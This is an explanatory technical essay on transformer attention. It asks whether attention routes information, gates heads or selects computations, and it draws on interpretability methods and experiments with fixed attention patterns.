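# Does attention in transformers route or gate computation?

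## How a transformer layer works, and four things "routing" can mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, and the same weights are then used for every prompt. Attention is the mechanism through which each position in the text uses information from earlier positions, but the network computes from the prompt itself how strongly each position draws on each of the others. Some researchers conclude that attention rewires the network for every input. Others hold that it only moves information around inside a fixed network. Both groups use the word "routing", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

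### From text to prediction

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a learned table called the embedding matrix. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

From there on, every position in the text has its own running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers can only add to this vector, so a later layer deletes something an earlier one wrote by adding its negative.

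Each transformer layer makes two such additions. In slightly simplified form, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them like this, with x for the residual stream at one position:

x′ = x + (head 1 + head 2 + … + head H)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The first line is the attention layer, which runs H attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs. The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second learned matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, another learned matrix converts the vector at the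 last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

Pythia-410M, a small open model, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

### The attention formula

A head starts by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices. This gives every position a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The head then computes

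softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q stacks the queries, one row per position, and K and V stack the keys and values in the same way. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. d is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. For each row, the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns the row into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and multiplying them by V gives each position a weighted average of the values. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so later positions get a weight of zero.

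Suppose a head at some position attends to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If different words change the scores to 0, 1 and 2, the third token supplies two thirds of the average instead of about a tenth, even though the network's learned parameters are the same.

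Finally, the head multiplies its average by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Queries and keys form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, made up of the values and the output matrix, determines what information the head moves from those positions and how it writes that information to the residual stream.

| Part of the network | Fixed after training | Computed from each prompt |
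|---|---|---|
| Attention head | query, key, value and output matrices | queries, keys, values, attention pattern, head output |
| MLP layer | its two matrices | neuron activations |
| Start and end | embedding and unembedding matrices | residual stream, logits |

Neuron activations also belong in the right-hand column, because a neuron that responds strongly to one prompt may be inactive on the next. Showing that attention's numbers change with the prompt is therefore not enough to show that attention reconfigures the network. Attention differs from neuron activations because its changing numbers are the strengths of connections between positions.

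### A network with fixed connections

In an ordinary feed-forward network, each connection has one strength, learned in training and the same for every input. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier that uses such fixed connections in place of attention but otherwise resembles a transformer. The model cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each. Its "token-mixing" layer takes the values of one feature across all the patches, multiplies them by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The first matrix has one column for each patch position, so an image of 196 patches needs 196 columns. When Tolstikhin and colleagues moved to higher resolutions, with more patches, they had to build larger matrices and fill them with copies of the old ones. An attention head computes its weights from the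 vectors it receives, so it doesn't need a column for each position.

*Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), a survey of such models, makes the same distinction: self-attention generates its mixing weights from the input, while token-mixing layers and convolutions keep theirs fixed. *HyperMixer* (2022) describes the token-mixing layer as a kind of global attention that is "static and position-modulated". Even with fixed weights, though, one patch can influence another more in one picture than in the next because of the nonlinear function.

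*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) takes the stronger view of attention, that it selects "what computation to perform on what quantities". It describes attention as a way to create dynamic connections between blocks of computation, where traditional networks have fixed ones. The quoted phrase implies that attention chooses both an operation and its inputs. A few paragraphs later, the paper compares a head to an argument slot of a function, which attention fills with one object or another. In that comparison, attention changes the function's input but not the function itself.

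### How researchers intervene

An attention map alone is weak evidence for either claim. A large weight on a position whose value vector is tiny contributes almost nothing, and a head may move information that no later layer uses. Researchers therefore change something inside the model and measure how the output changes.

Ablation removes a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts.

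Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher could save the output of one MLP layer during the Louvre run, insert it into the Colosseum run, and check whether the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the layer processes information about the landmark. Ablating the layer instead would also disrupt whatever it does for English grammar.

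Pattern patching copies only a head's attention pattern from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The head then weights positions as it did on the first prompt, but the values it moves come from the second. The `transformer_lens.patching` module in TransformerLens, a library for this kind of research, has separate functions for patching a head's output, query, key, value and pattern, so comparing their effects is routine.

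All of these methods can mislead. If either of two heads is enough for a task, breaking one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If the task needs both, restoring only one in a broken run also changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions of patching as separate tests. Inserting values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows what is necessary to keep the behaviour, and inserting clean values into a corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore it. They also describe backup heads, which take over a task when another head drops out and so make that head look less important than it was. Zero ablation can also put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, as *reward-lens* (2026) notes. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, conclude that the effect of removing a head can reflect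 mere disruption, so they also score heads on whether patching in an average moves the answer in the expected direction.

### Four claims

"Routing" and "gating" can refer to at least four claims about attention, and one could be true of a network while the others are false.

**Information routing** is the claim that the prompt determines which positions' content reaches which other positions. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) defines it as requiring attention weights that depend on what is at each position, not only on where it is. A head that always attends to the previous token moves information but fails this condition. One could confirm the claim by showing that prompts of equal length with different words produce different attention patterns, and that the difference matters, for instance because patching the pattern changes the answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) has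 two suitable tools. One cuts a chosen link by setting its score to minus one billion before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The other replaces the keys and values at one input digit with those from a second prompt, only for the positions that produce the answer, and records which prompt's answer the model gives. The claim would fail for a model that did equally well with every attention pattern frozen to one that depends on position alone.

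**Head gating** is the claim that the prompt determines how much a head adds at a position, down to almost nothing. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) explains why this does not follow from the attention formula. Gates and attention both work by multiplication, but attention weights have to sum to one and gates do not, so a network can shut all its gates at once. A softmax cannot give every position a weight of zero. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) credits Miller (2023) with the remark that softmax attention cannot output nothing. A head can come close if it puts its weight on a position with a very small value vector, often the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. Some designers build the gate in. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a description of a language model, each head's output is multiplied by

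g = σ(w · x)

where x is the vector at the current position, w is a learned vector, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

For a head without such a device, we can test for gating by measuring the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. If the head gates, this length should vary widely with the prompt, and ablating the head should matter where the length is large and make no difference where it is close to zero. A head that writes about the same amount on every prompt would be evidence against gating, as would one that writes almost nothing on any prompt, since that head is unused.

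**Computation selection** is the claim that attention determines, from the prompt, which of several learned operations the model performs. It is the most interesting of the four and the hardest to test. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) offers a good starting point with small transformers that learn to add seven to a number. The tens digit goes up by one if the units produce a carry and otherwise stays the same, so the same output position requires different operations on different inputs. The experimenters pair an input that produces a carry with one that doesn't, copy the output of either the attention layer or the MLP layer from one run into the other, and count how often the predicted digit flips.

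A flip after patching the attention output would not be enough to show computation selection. The attention layer may only have passed on the information that there is a carry, with a fixed MLP layer doing the rest, which would be information routing. Pattern patching is a stronger test. Under computation selection, transplanting the pattern alone, while the receiving run keeps its own values, should make the model perform the other operation for many different operands. If the transplant changes only which operand the model uses, or if the operation depends on the values rather than the pattern, the claim fails in the case tested.

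No experiment can fully settle whether attention picks an operation or supplies an input, because the answer depends on how we describe the computation. We can describe adding and subtracting as two operations or as a single function with an extra input for "plus" or "minus". A test is therefore informative only if the researcher has defined beforehand what counts as a separate operation and where in the network it is.

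**Skipped computation** is the claim that the unselected parts of the network do not run at all. We can test this without patching, by checking which multiplications the computer performs. The claim is false of a standard transformer, which researchers call dense, because the sum over heads goes from 1 to H on every prompt. A head that puts 99.9% of its weight on one token still computes queries, keys and values for all of them, and a head whose output is close to zero takes as much computation as any other. The formula excludes only links to later positions, and these are the same for every text.

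It is true of a mixture of experts. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Networks*, a survey of networks that adapt to their input, write such a layer as

y = α₁F₁(x) + α₂F₂(x) + … + α_N F_N(x)

where the F's are subnetworks, the "experts", and a small gating module computes the α's from x. In the older "soft" version every α can be above zero, and every expert runs, however little it contributes. A dense transformer's heads are like that. The "hard" version keeps only the K largest α's and sets the rest to zero, and an expert whose α is zero does not run. With eight experts and K = 2, six of them do no work for a given token, and the next token may get a different pair. This is why developers state a number of active parameters, those in use for any one token, apart from the total; for Step 3.5 Flash it is 11 billion.

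In mixture-of-experts transformers, the experts usually replace the MLP layer. The attention heads still run on every token, and the gating module chooses which experts run, so attention does not switch off the experts that are skipped.

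## What the equations of attention imply

The attention formula has a part that changes with every prompt and a part that is fixed after training. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the formula to separate these two parts, which lets researchers work out what a single head can and cannot do before running any experiment.

### Where a head attends and what it carries

Write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j, W_V and W_O for a head's value and output matrices, and A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j in the attention pattern A. We can then rearrange the head's output at position i, W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j), as

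h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Each A_ij is a single number, so it can move to the front, which leaves the two matrices next to each other. For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

Here x is the whole table of vectors, one per position. The tensor product ⊗ means that the two factors act on different sides of this table. A mixes positions, and W_O W_V changes the entries within each position's vector. A depends on the prompt, since A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x) if we leave out the division by √d. W_O W_V, the OV circuit, is the same matrix for every prompt and position.

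Suppose two positions have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output matrix leaves vectors unchanged. With the attention pattern (0.9, 0.1), the head outputs

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the attention pattern (0.9, 0.1) it outputs (0.9, 0.1), and with the pattern (0.1, 0.9) it outputs (0.1, 0.9). A later layer that reads the first entry receives nine times as much in the first case as in the second, although the values and the matrices are the same. But the pattern can only average the two values, not negate or enlarge them, so every output has the form (a, 1 − a), with a between 0 and 1. No prompt can make the head output (1, −1) or (0, 0) from these values.

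This is why Elhage and colleagues describe heads as moving information. Each head transforms that information in a fixed way, given by W_O W_V, but the information itself also varies with the prompt. From the second layer on, the vectors that W_O W_V acts on include whatever earlier layers have added.

### Freezing the pattern

As a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has attention layers but no MLP layers, like the small models they study, its logits in the second run are a linear function of its tokens.

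Linear means that inputs contribute separately and in proportion. In the example above, with the pattern held at (0.9, 0.1), doubling the first value to (2, 0) changes the output to (1.8, 0.1), and the second value contributes the same as before. The result stays linear with more layers, since a linear function of a linear function is linear. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters a layer. The scale depends on the vector, so strictly we have to freeze it as well.

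In an attention-only model, the only nonlinear step is computing the attention patterns. Prompts that produce the same patterns therefore share one linear map from tokens to logits, while different patterns generally give different maps. One could call this reconfiguration, because the map changes from prompt to prompt. One could equally say that only the mixing between positions changes, because every OV matrix stays fixed.

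The frozen-pattern argument can't settle whether attention routes or gates computation, because freezing the attention patterns removes their dependence on the input, which is what people disagree about. In a normal run, changing a word changes both what the heads carry and where they attend. Freezing does separate that dependence from the rest of the computation, which is why some methods for tracing a model's computation freeze the patterns.

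### How one head affects another

First-layer heads add their outputs to the residual stream, which second-layer heads then read. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition.

V-composition yields nothing new in kind. If the earlier head has pattern A¹ and OV matrix W¹, and the later head has A² and W², then chaining them gives

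(A² ⊗ W²)(A¹ ⊗ W¹) = (A² A¹) ⊗ (W² W¹)

The right-hand side has the same form as a single head, with one attention pattern and one fixed matrix, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If one head fetches the subject of a clause and another attends to the previous clause, the pair can fetch the subject of the previous clause, routing information in two hops.

Q-composition and K-composition don't reduce in this way, because the earlier head's output goes into the later head's softmax. The earlier head can therefore change A², and with it where the later head attends. The best-known case is the induction head, which locates an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. This requires keys computed from the output of a head in an earlier layer.

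The distinction holds for one pair of heads at a time. A virtual head's output can still enter the queries or keys of a third head in a later layer. In a full transformer, MLP layers also write to the residual stream, so they help configure later attention patterns.

Elhage and colleagues used frozen attention patterns to measure how much virtual heads matter in a two-layer model. They recorded all the patterns and reused them in every later run. In the next run, they saved each head's output but passed zeros onward, so that only the direct path from token to prediction affected the model's error. In each further run, they passed on the outputs saved in the previous one, which allowed chains one head longer. With the patterns fixed, any change in the error between runs had to come from V-composition. Chains of two heads made little difference. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in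 larger models, which have far more possible pairs of heads.

### What a single head cannot select

A one-layer attention-only model can learn rules about three words, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. An attention head at the current word attends to an earlier word and makes certain next words more likely. In "keep … in mind", the earlier word is "keep", the current word is "in" and the next word is "mind". "Keep … at bay" works the same way.

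The QK circuit links the earlier word to the current one. The OV circuit links the earlier word to the next one. Nothing inside the head links the current word to the next, so the head can only represent functions of the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

with a for the earlier word, b for the current word and c for the next. Suppose that full attention to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by 2 and that of "bay" by 1, and that the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at".

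| Current word | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| at | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

When a head attends to "keep", the current word changes how much the head adds to the scores for "mind" and "bay", but not the ratio between the two additions. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and often found them in the weights of their one-layer models, though they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting.

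This limits computation selection, because the prompt controls how strongly the head applies its one operation to "keep" but cannot make it apply another. A model can get around the limit in at least two ways. First, an MLP layer at the current position receives both the word "in" and whatever the head brought from "keep", so it can respond to the combination. In that case, the MLP layer selects the computation and the head only supplies an input. Second, the model can use two heads, one that attends from "in" to "keep" and promotes "mind", and another that attends from "at" to "keep" and promotes "bay". Here attention chooses between two learned operations, because the prompt determines which of two fixed OV matrices acts on "keep".

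*Compositional Attention* (2021) treats the same restriction as a design fault. It describes standard heads as having a rigid mapping between search (finding a position) and retrieval (extracting something from it). Its alternative separates the two and adds a second soft competition that pairs searches with retrievals according to context. Such a head could find "keep" from both "in" and "at" and extract something different each time. The design did better than standard attention on a variety of tasks, including some that differed from the training data. The rigidity therefore hurts performance on those tasks, though several standard heads together may already avoid much of the problem.

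### Several heads as a choice of operation

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, start from what several heads can do together. An attention layer adds up contributions from every head and every position. Elhage and colleagues take one head at a time and add up its positions. Schug and colleagues take one pair of positions at a time and add up the heads:

output at q = Σ_k ( Σ_h a_hqk W_O^h W_V^h ) x_k

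Here q is the position that reads, k is a position it reads from, and a_hqk is the attention weight that head h gives to k. The expression in brackets is a matrix that changes with the prompt and with the pair of positions. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. In this interpretation, the attention weights that the H heads give to one pair form a list of H numbers, the "latent code", which sets the weights of a small linear network that processes x_k.

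Suppose one head's OV matrix leaves a two-entry vector unchanged, another's swaps the entries, and both heads can attend to a position holding (3, 1). If only the first head attends to it, the result is (3, 1). If only the second does, the result is (1, 3), and if both give it a weight of one half, the result is (2, 2). The information comes from the same position in all three cases, so only the operation applied to it differs. In practice, though, the head that doesn't attend to this position also adds something from elsewhere, unless the value there is close to zero.

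The rearrangement is exact and holds for ordinary softmax attention. It proves that one attention layer can apply different linear operations to the same vector on different prompts, which is a simple form of computation selection. The choice is narrow, because every available operation is a weighted sum of the same H matrices. With one head, the prompt can only scale a single matrix.

The rearrangement can't show that trained models use this ability. Both ways of grouping the sum give identical outputs, so measuring the output can't provide evidence for one over the other. However, experiments can test whether the latent code varies with the operation a task requires.

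Schug and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find out. In one task, the prompt contains worked examples of an unknown logical function on numbers between 0 and 1, and the model has to apply the function to a new case. "And" means the smaller of two numbers, "or" means the larger, and "not x" means 1 − x. Each function joins several terms with "or". The researchers kept some combinations of terms out of the training data but included each term in other combinations.

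They then collected the attention weight that the final token gave to itself in each head, and trained a simple classifier that could identify the function's terms from those weights, even for unseen combinations. Because the token was attending to itself, the weights measure how strongly each OV matrix acted on the same vector. The result is therefore more relevant to computation selection than an ordinary attention map, whose weights mostly show where information came from.

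Their second task adapts Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of figures. Each panel holds four whole numbers from 0 to 7, and each number changes along a row according to one of eight rules, such as addition. The model receives eight panels and predicts the ninth. The experimenters held out a quarter of the rule combinations from training. With enough data and size, the models solved about 80% of the problems built from those combinations. The final layer's latent codes clustered by rule, and a classifier could again identify the rule from them on unseen combinations.

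Reading a rule from attention weights doesn't prove that the weights make the model apply the rule. The weights could reflect a decision that an earlier layer has already made and passed on by other means. Patching attention patterns from one task into another would test this directly.

When Schug and colleagues cut the number of heads to one, accuracy on unseen rule combinations fell noticeably. This fits the hypernetwork account, but a layer with one head also has only one attention pattern, so it can't gather different information from different positions, and that loss of routing would also lower accuracy.

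Schug and colleagues also built a variant, HYLA, which puts a nonlinear function between the value and output matrices and normalises the attention weights across heads. HYLA generalised better than standard attention on both tasks, most clearly on the grids when models were small or had seen fewer problems. In language models with 50 million parameters, it beat linear attention, which omits the softmax, and came close to softmax attention. Strengthening the mechanism therefore helps, at least at this scale. They leave open whether large pretrained models have similarly structured codes.

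### Attention as weights written by the prompt

An older account also has the prompt setting a matrix, but builds it from different material. Drop the softmax, and a head's average becomes a sum that we can regroup:

Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

On the left, the head compares the query with every key and adds up the values, weighted by the results. On the right, each position first contributes the outer product of its value and key, a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. These tables add up to one matrix, which multiplies the query the way an ordinary layer's weights multiply its input.

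If the values are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each key equals its value, the matrix leaves every query unchanged, so the query (3, 1) gives (3, 1). If another prompt swaps the keys, the matrix swaps the query's entries, and (3, 1) gives (1, 3).

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) shows that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, writes the "fast" weights of a second network by adding outer products as the input arrives. The paper also infers a limit on how much the fast weights can store. If each key has two entries, for instance, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other, so retrieving one item from a larger set also brings in parts of others.

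The equivalence with fast weights is exact for linearised attention. Ordinary softmax attention exponentiates the score, so no matrix of fixed size can replace the sum over positions for every possible query. A standard transformer therefore has to keep all the keys and values, and fast weights are only an analogy for most large language models.

The two accounts also make different claims about computation. Schug and colleagues point out that fast weights come from a sum over positions, whereas their own matrix comes from a sum over heads. Their hypernetwork mixes operations that training has stored in the OV matrices. A fast-weight matrix consists of content from the prompt, so the model builds an operation from that content instead of selecting a learned one. The fast-weight calculation is still a lookup, in which a query retrieves the values whose keys match it, and describing it as a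 program written by the prompt doesn't change the result.

Other accounts come closer to pure redescription. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) writes that the product of queries and keys gives "an input-dependent computation graph rather than a fixed routing structure". The paper credits this idea to Elhage and colleagues, who took the same product to determine where information moves from. Dhayalkar then proposes that keys act as roles, such as subject or object, and values as whatever fills them. He presents this as a conceptual synthesis and accepts that real attention heads fit it only approximately. The proposal may suggest useful experiments, but it provides no evidence for calling the result of the query-key product a new computation graph.

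### Gates between neurons

"Gating" has a technical meaning that is wider than head gating. Baldi and Vershynin (2023), in *The Quarks of Attention*, set out to list every basic way in which one part of a neural network can control another. An ordinary artificial neuron involves connection weights, an activation (the weighted sum of its inputs) and an output. A controlling signal could come from any of these three, act on any of them, and do so by addition or multiplication, which makes 18 combinations. Baldi and Vershynin keep the six in which the signal is a neuron's output, and narrow these down to three:

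- Multiplexing adds the signal to another neuron's activation. A large negative signal can force that neuron off.
- Output gating multiplies another neuron's output, which affects everything that neuron feeds into.
- Synaptic gating multiplies a single connection weight, which affects only the neuron at the end of that connection.

Attention uses two kinds of multiplication, output gating and synaptic gating. With n positions and queries of m entries, a head that can attend in both directions needs mn² output gates to compute its dot products and n² synaptic gates to weight its values. For 1,000 positions and 64 entries per query, that is 64 million output gates and one million synaptic gates.

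Baldi and Vershynin write that synaptic gating has the effect of "changing the program being executed by the attended network". They apply this description to any signal that multiplies a connection weight, so it does not amount to the strong claim about attention. In a transformer, such a gate sets the strength of one link between two positions, without gating a head or skipping computation.

Baldi and Vershynin also prove a theorem about how much gating adds. They define the capacity of a circuit as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute as its weights vary. Their basic unit is the linear threshold gate, which takes n binary inputs, forms a weighted sum, and gives one of two outputs depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. One such gate has a capacity of about n². If a second gate with the same n inputs multiplies the output of the first, the capacity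 is

2n²(1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. One of the added functions is exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No single threshold gate can compute it. A gate for "at least one", multiplied by a gate for "not both", can.

The pair of gates has twice as many weights as a single gate, which makes the doubling less impressive. Baldi and Vershynin give the same figure, 2n², for an ordinary network in which two threshold gates feed a third, so the advantage of multiplication is that it saves a layer. The theorem also concerns binary inputs and threshold gates, and doesn't cover softmax or training.

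They use a separate, cruder count to bound the capacity of attention itself. If the values are fixed and the n queries and n keys can be any binary vectors with m entries, there are at most 2^(2mn) settings, so the capacity is at most 2mn. This limits how many configurations could exist, but a trained model might use very few of them.

### An MLP layer also changes with its input

Much of what people say about attention's flexibility is also true of an MLP layer. The ReLU, a common nonlinear function, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Baldi and Vershynin note that it is equivalent to a linear unit gated by a threshold unit. We can therefore write a whole ReLU layer as

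W₂ D W₁ x

where D is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. D depends on the input. Consider a layer with a single number as input and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose outputs it adds. When x is 3, only the first neuron is active and the layer multiplies x by 1. When x is −3, only the second is active and the layer multiplies x by −1. This tiny network computes the absolute value, and it does so by applying one of two linear operations depending on the input.

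If we record D on one input and hold it fixed, the MLP layer becomes linear, just as an attention layer does when we freeze its pattern. Elhage and colleagues write that GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU, prevents them from treating MLP layers as linear in the way they treat attention. That is true when the neurons can respond to the input, but attention is also nonlinear when its patterns can change. MLP layers therefore also apply a different matrix to each prompt.

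What attention adds is multiplication between the contents of different positions. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) makes this visible by writing the score between positions i and j, without the softmax, entry by entry:

A_ij = Σ_αβ C_αβ X_iα X_jβ

C is the product of the query and key matrices, and X_iα is entry α of the vector at position i. Every term in the score between positions i and j multiplies an entry from one position by an entry from the other. The head then multiplies the score by the value at j, which also depends on the vector at j. If we double every vector that enters a ReLU layer without bias terms, the same neurons stay active and the output doubles. In attention without the softmax, the queries, keys and values all double, so the output grows eightfold. Real transformers rescale their vectors before each layer, so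 this comparison only illustrates the difference in form.

| Layer | Connects positions | Can apply a different linear map to each input | Multiplies the contents of two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer in a transformer | no | yes | no |
| Token-mixing layer in MLP-Mixer | yes | yes | no |
| Attention with a frozen pattern | yes | no | no |
| Attention | yes | yes | yes |

Such products let attention compare two positions with little computation. Suppose queries and keys contain only 1 and −1. Entries that agree add 1 to the dot product and entries that disagree subtract 1, so (1, −1, 1) scores 3 against itself and 1 against (1, −1, −1). A single score thus measures how well two positions match, whatever they contain. Each score compares only two positions, so a standard transformer has to combine several heads or layers to compare three or more. *A Theoretical Study* also defines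 a "HyperAttention" whose scores multiply entries from three or more positions.

A network without built-in multiplication needs more steps to make the same comparison. Baldi and Vershynin construct one that computes a dot product in four layers, using logarithms and exponentials, and they estimate that reproducing the dot products, the softmax and the weighting of values would take about ten layers in total. They also point out that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The argument for built-in multiplication is therefore that it allows smaller circuits and easier learning.

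## Models trained with fixed attention patterns

If information routing matters, a transformer should perform worse when its heads are forced to use the same attention pattern for every prompt. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and how much performance drops depends mostly on the task. With fixed patterns, small transformers can still add ten-digit numbers and judge whether a review is positive, but they can hardly look up the value that a prompt pairs with a given key.

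### Fixing the pattern and fixing the weights

Researchers use "frozen" and "random" for two different changes to attention. One fixes the attention pattern, so position 10 gives position 3 the same weight in every text. The other fixes only the query and key matrices. The pattern still varies between texts, because the head multiplies those matrices by vectors that depend on the text.

A model can learn to control where a head attends even if the head's query and key matrices keep their random initial values, because training can change the vectors that these matrices compare. Suppose the matrices happen to score each position by the second entry of its vector whenever the attending position's vector is (1, 0). If that position needs to attend to a name, training can change the embeddings or the output of earlier layers so that the second entry is large wherever there is a name.

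*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that froze the attention weights of a pretrained 160-million-parameter Pythia model and kept training its MLP layers, with one sequence repeated once in every 10,000 examples. The model memorised 40 tokens of the sequence on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. It was reusing heads that pretraining had already shaped, and their attention patterns still varied with the text.

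In *Synthesizer* (2020), an early test of fixed patterns, Tay, Bahri and colleagues replaced the comparison of queries and keys with "synthetic" weights and reported competitive results on translation, language modelling and language-understanding tests. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) describes the design's two main versions separately. The Dense Synthesizer computes each position's weights from that position's own vector, so its pattern varies with the prompt even though it never compares two positions. The Random Synthesizer uses one matrix for all inputs, so only this version tests a fixed pattern. *FNet* (2021) went further and mixed positions with a Fourier transform, which has no learned weights.

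gMLP, another attention-free design of that period, gave early evidence of a weakness in fixed mixing. According to *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), it matched transformers at filling in hidden words but did worse on tasks that relate one sentence to another. Its designers closed the gap by adding a small single-head attention module.

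### Averaged patterns in pretrained models

These designs fix the mixing from the start of training. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) instead started with models already trained with ordinary attention. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts and used that average for every input. They did this to two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole text in both directions. They kept the models' weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

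With every pattern constant, scores fell by 8% on average. Hassid and colleagues conclude that these models rely on attention only moderately. But they also tried setting all the attention weights to zero, and those scores show how much of each task needs no attention at all. These are the results for the smaller RoBERTa, with a last column that gives the share of attention's benefit that the averaged patterns keep:

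| Task | Ordinary attention | Averaged patterns | No attention | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

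Attention adds 0.12 to the MNLI score, and the averaged patterns lose 0.09 of that, or three quarters. The two tasks that compare a pair of sentences keep the least of attention's benefit, and gMLP has the same weakness, though the paraphrase figure is very rough because it rests on differences of 0.02 and 0.05. Tagging a word mostly requires its immediate neighbours, which a fixed pattern can supply.

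The averages also help to explain why the drop is not larger. In about 90% of them, each token attends mainly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the special markers that open and separate the sentences. The position of the separating markers normally depends on sentence length, but Hassid and colleagues moved them to fixed positions so that an average could consistently put weight on them. This made constant patterns more workable.

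Hassid and colleagues tested which heads depend on the input by making each head mix its own attention pattern with the average pattern in a learned proportion. They then made the patterns constant in the heads that relied most on the average. In almost every case, doing this to half of the heads caused no major drop in performance. Across the six models, those with better original scores lost more when all patterns were constant.

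Performance fell more on predicting hidden words than on the six tasks. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from a starting value of about 2. Hassid and colleagues suspect that this is because these models specialised in predicting hidden words and so adapt badly to any change in that task. To check this, they tested ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, and its log perplexity rose by only 0.44. However, ELECTRA started at 3.51, so its predictions had less room to worsen. Models trained with fixed patterns from the start have all of training to adapt to them, so testing such models can show whether word prediction itself needs varying patterns.

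### Training with fixed patterns from the start

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models of about 500 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. They fixed the attention patterns by computing queries and keys from the same random vectors for every text, and computed only the values from the actual text. In a second version, they computed queries and keys from one fixed passage. The query and key matrices were still trained, so each head could learn a useful pattern, but it had to use that pattern for every input.

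| Model | Mean accuracy, seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Patterns from random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
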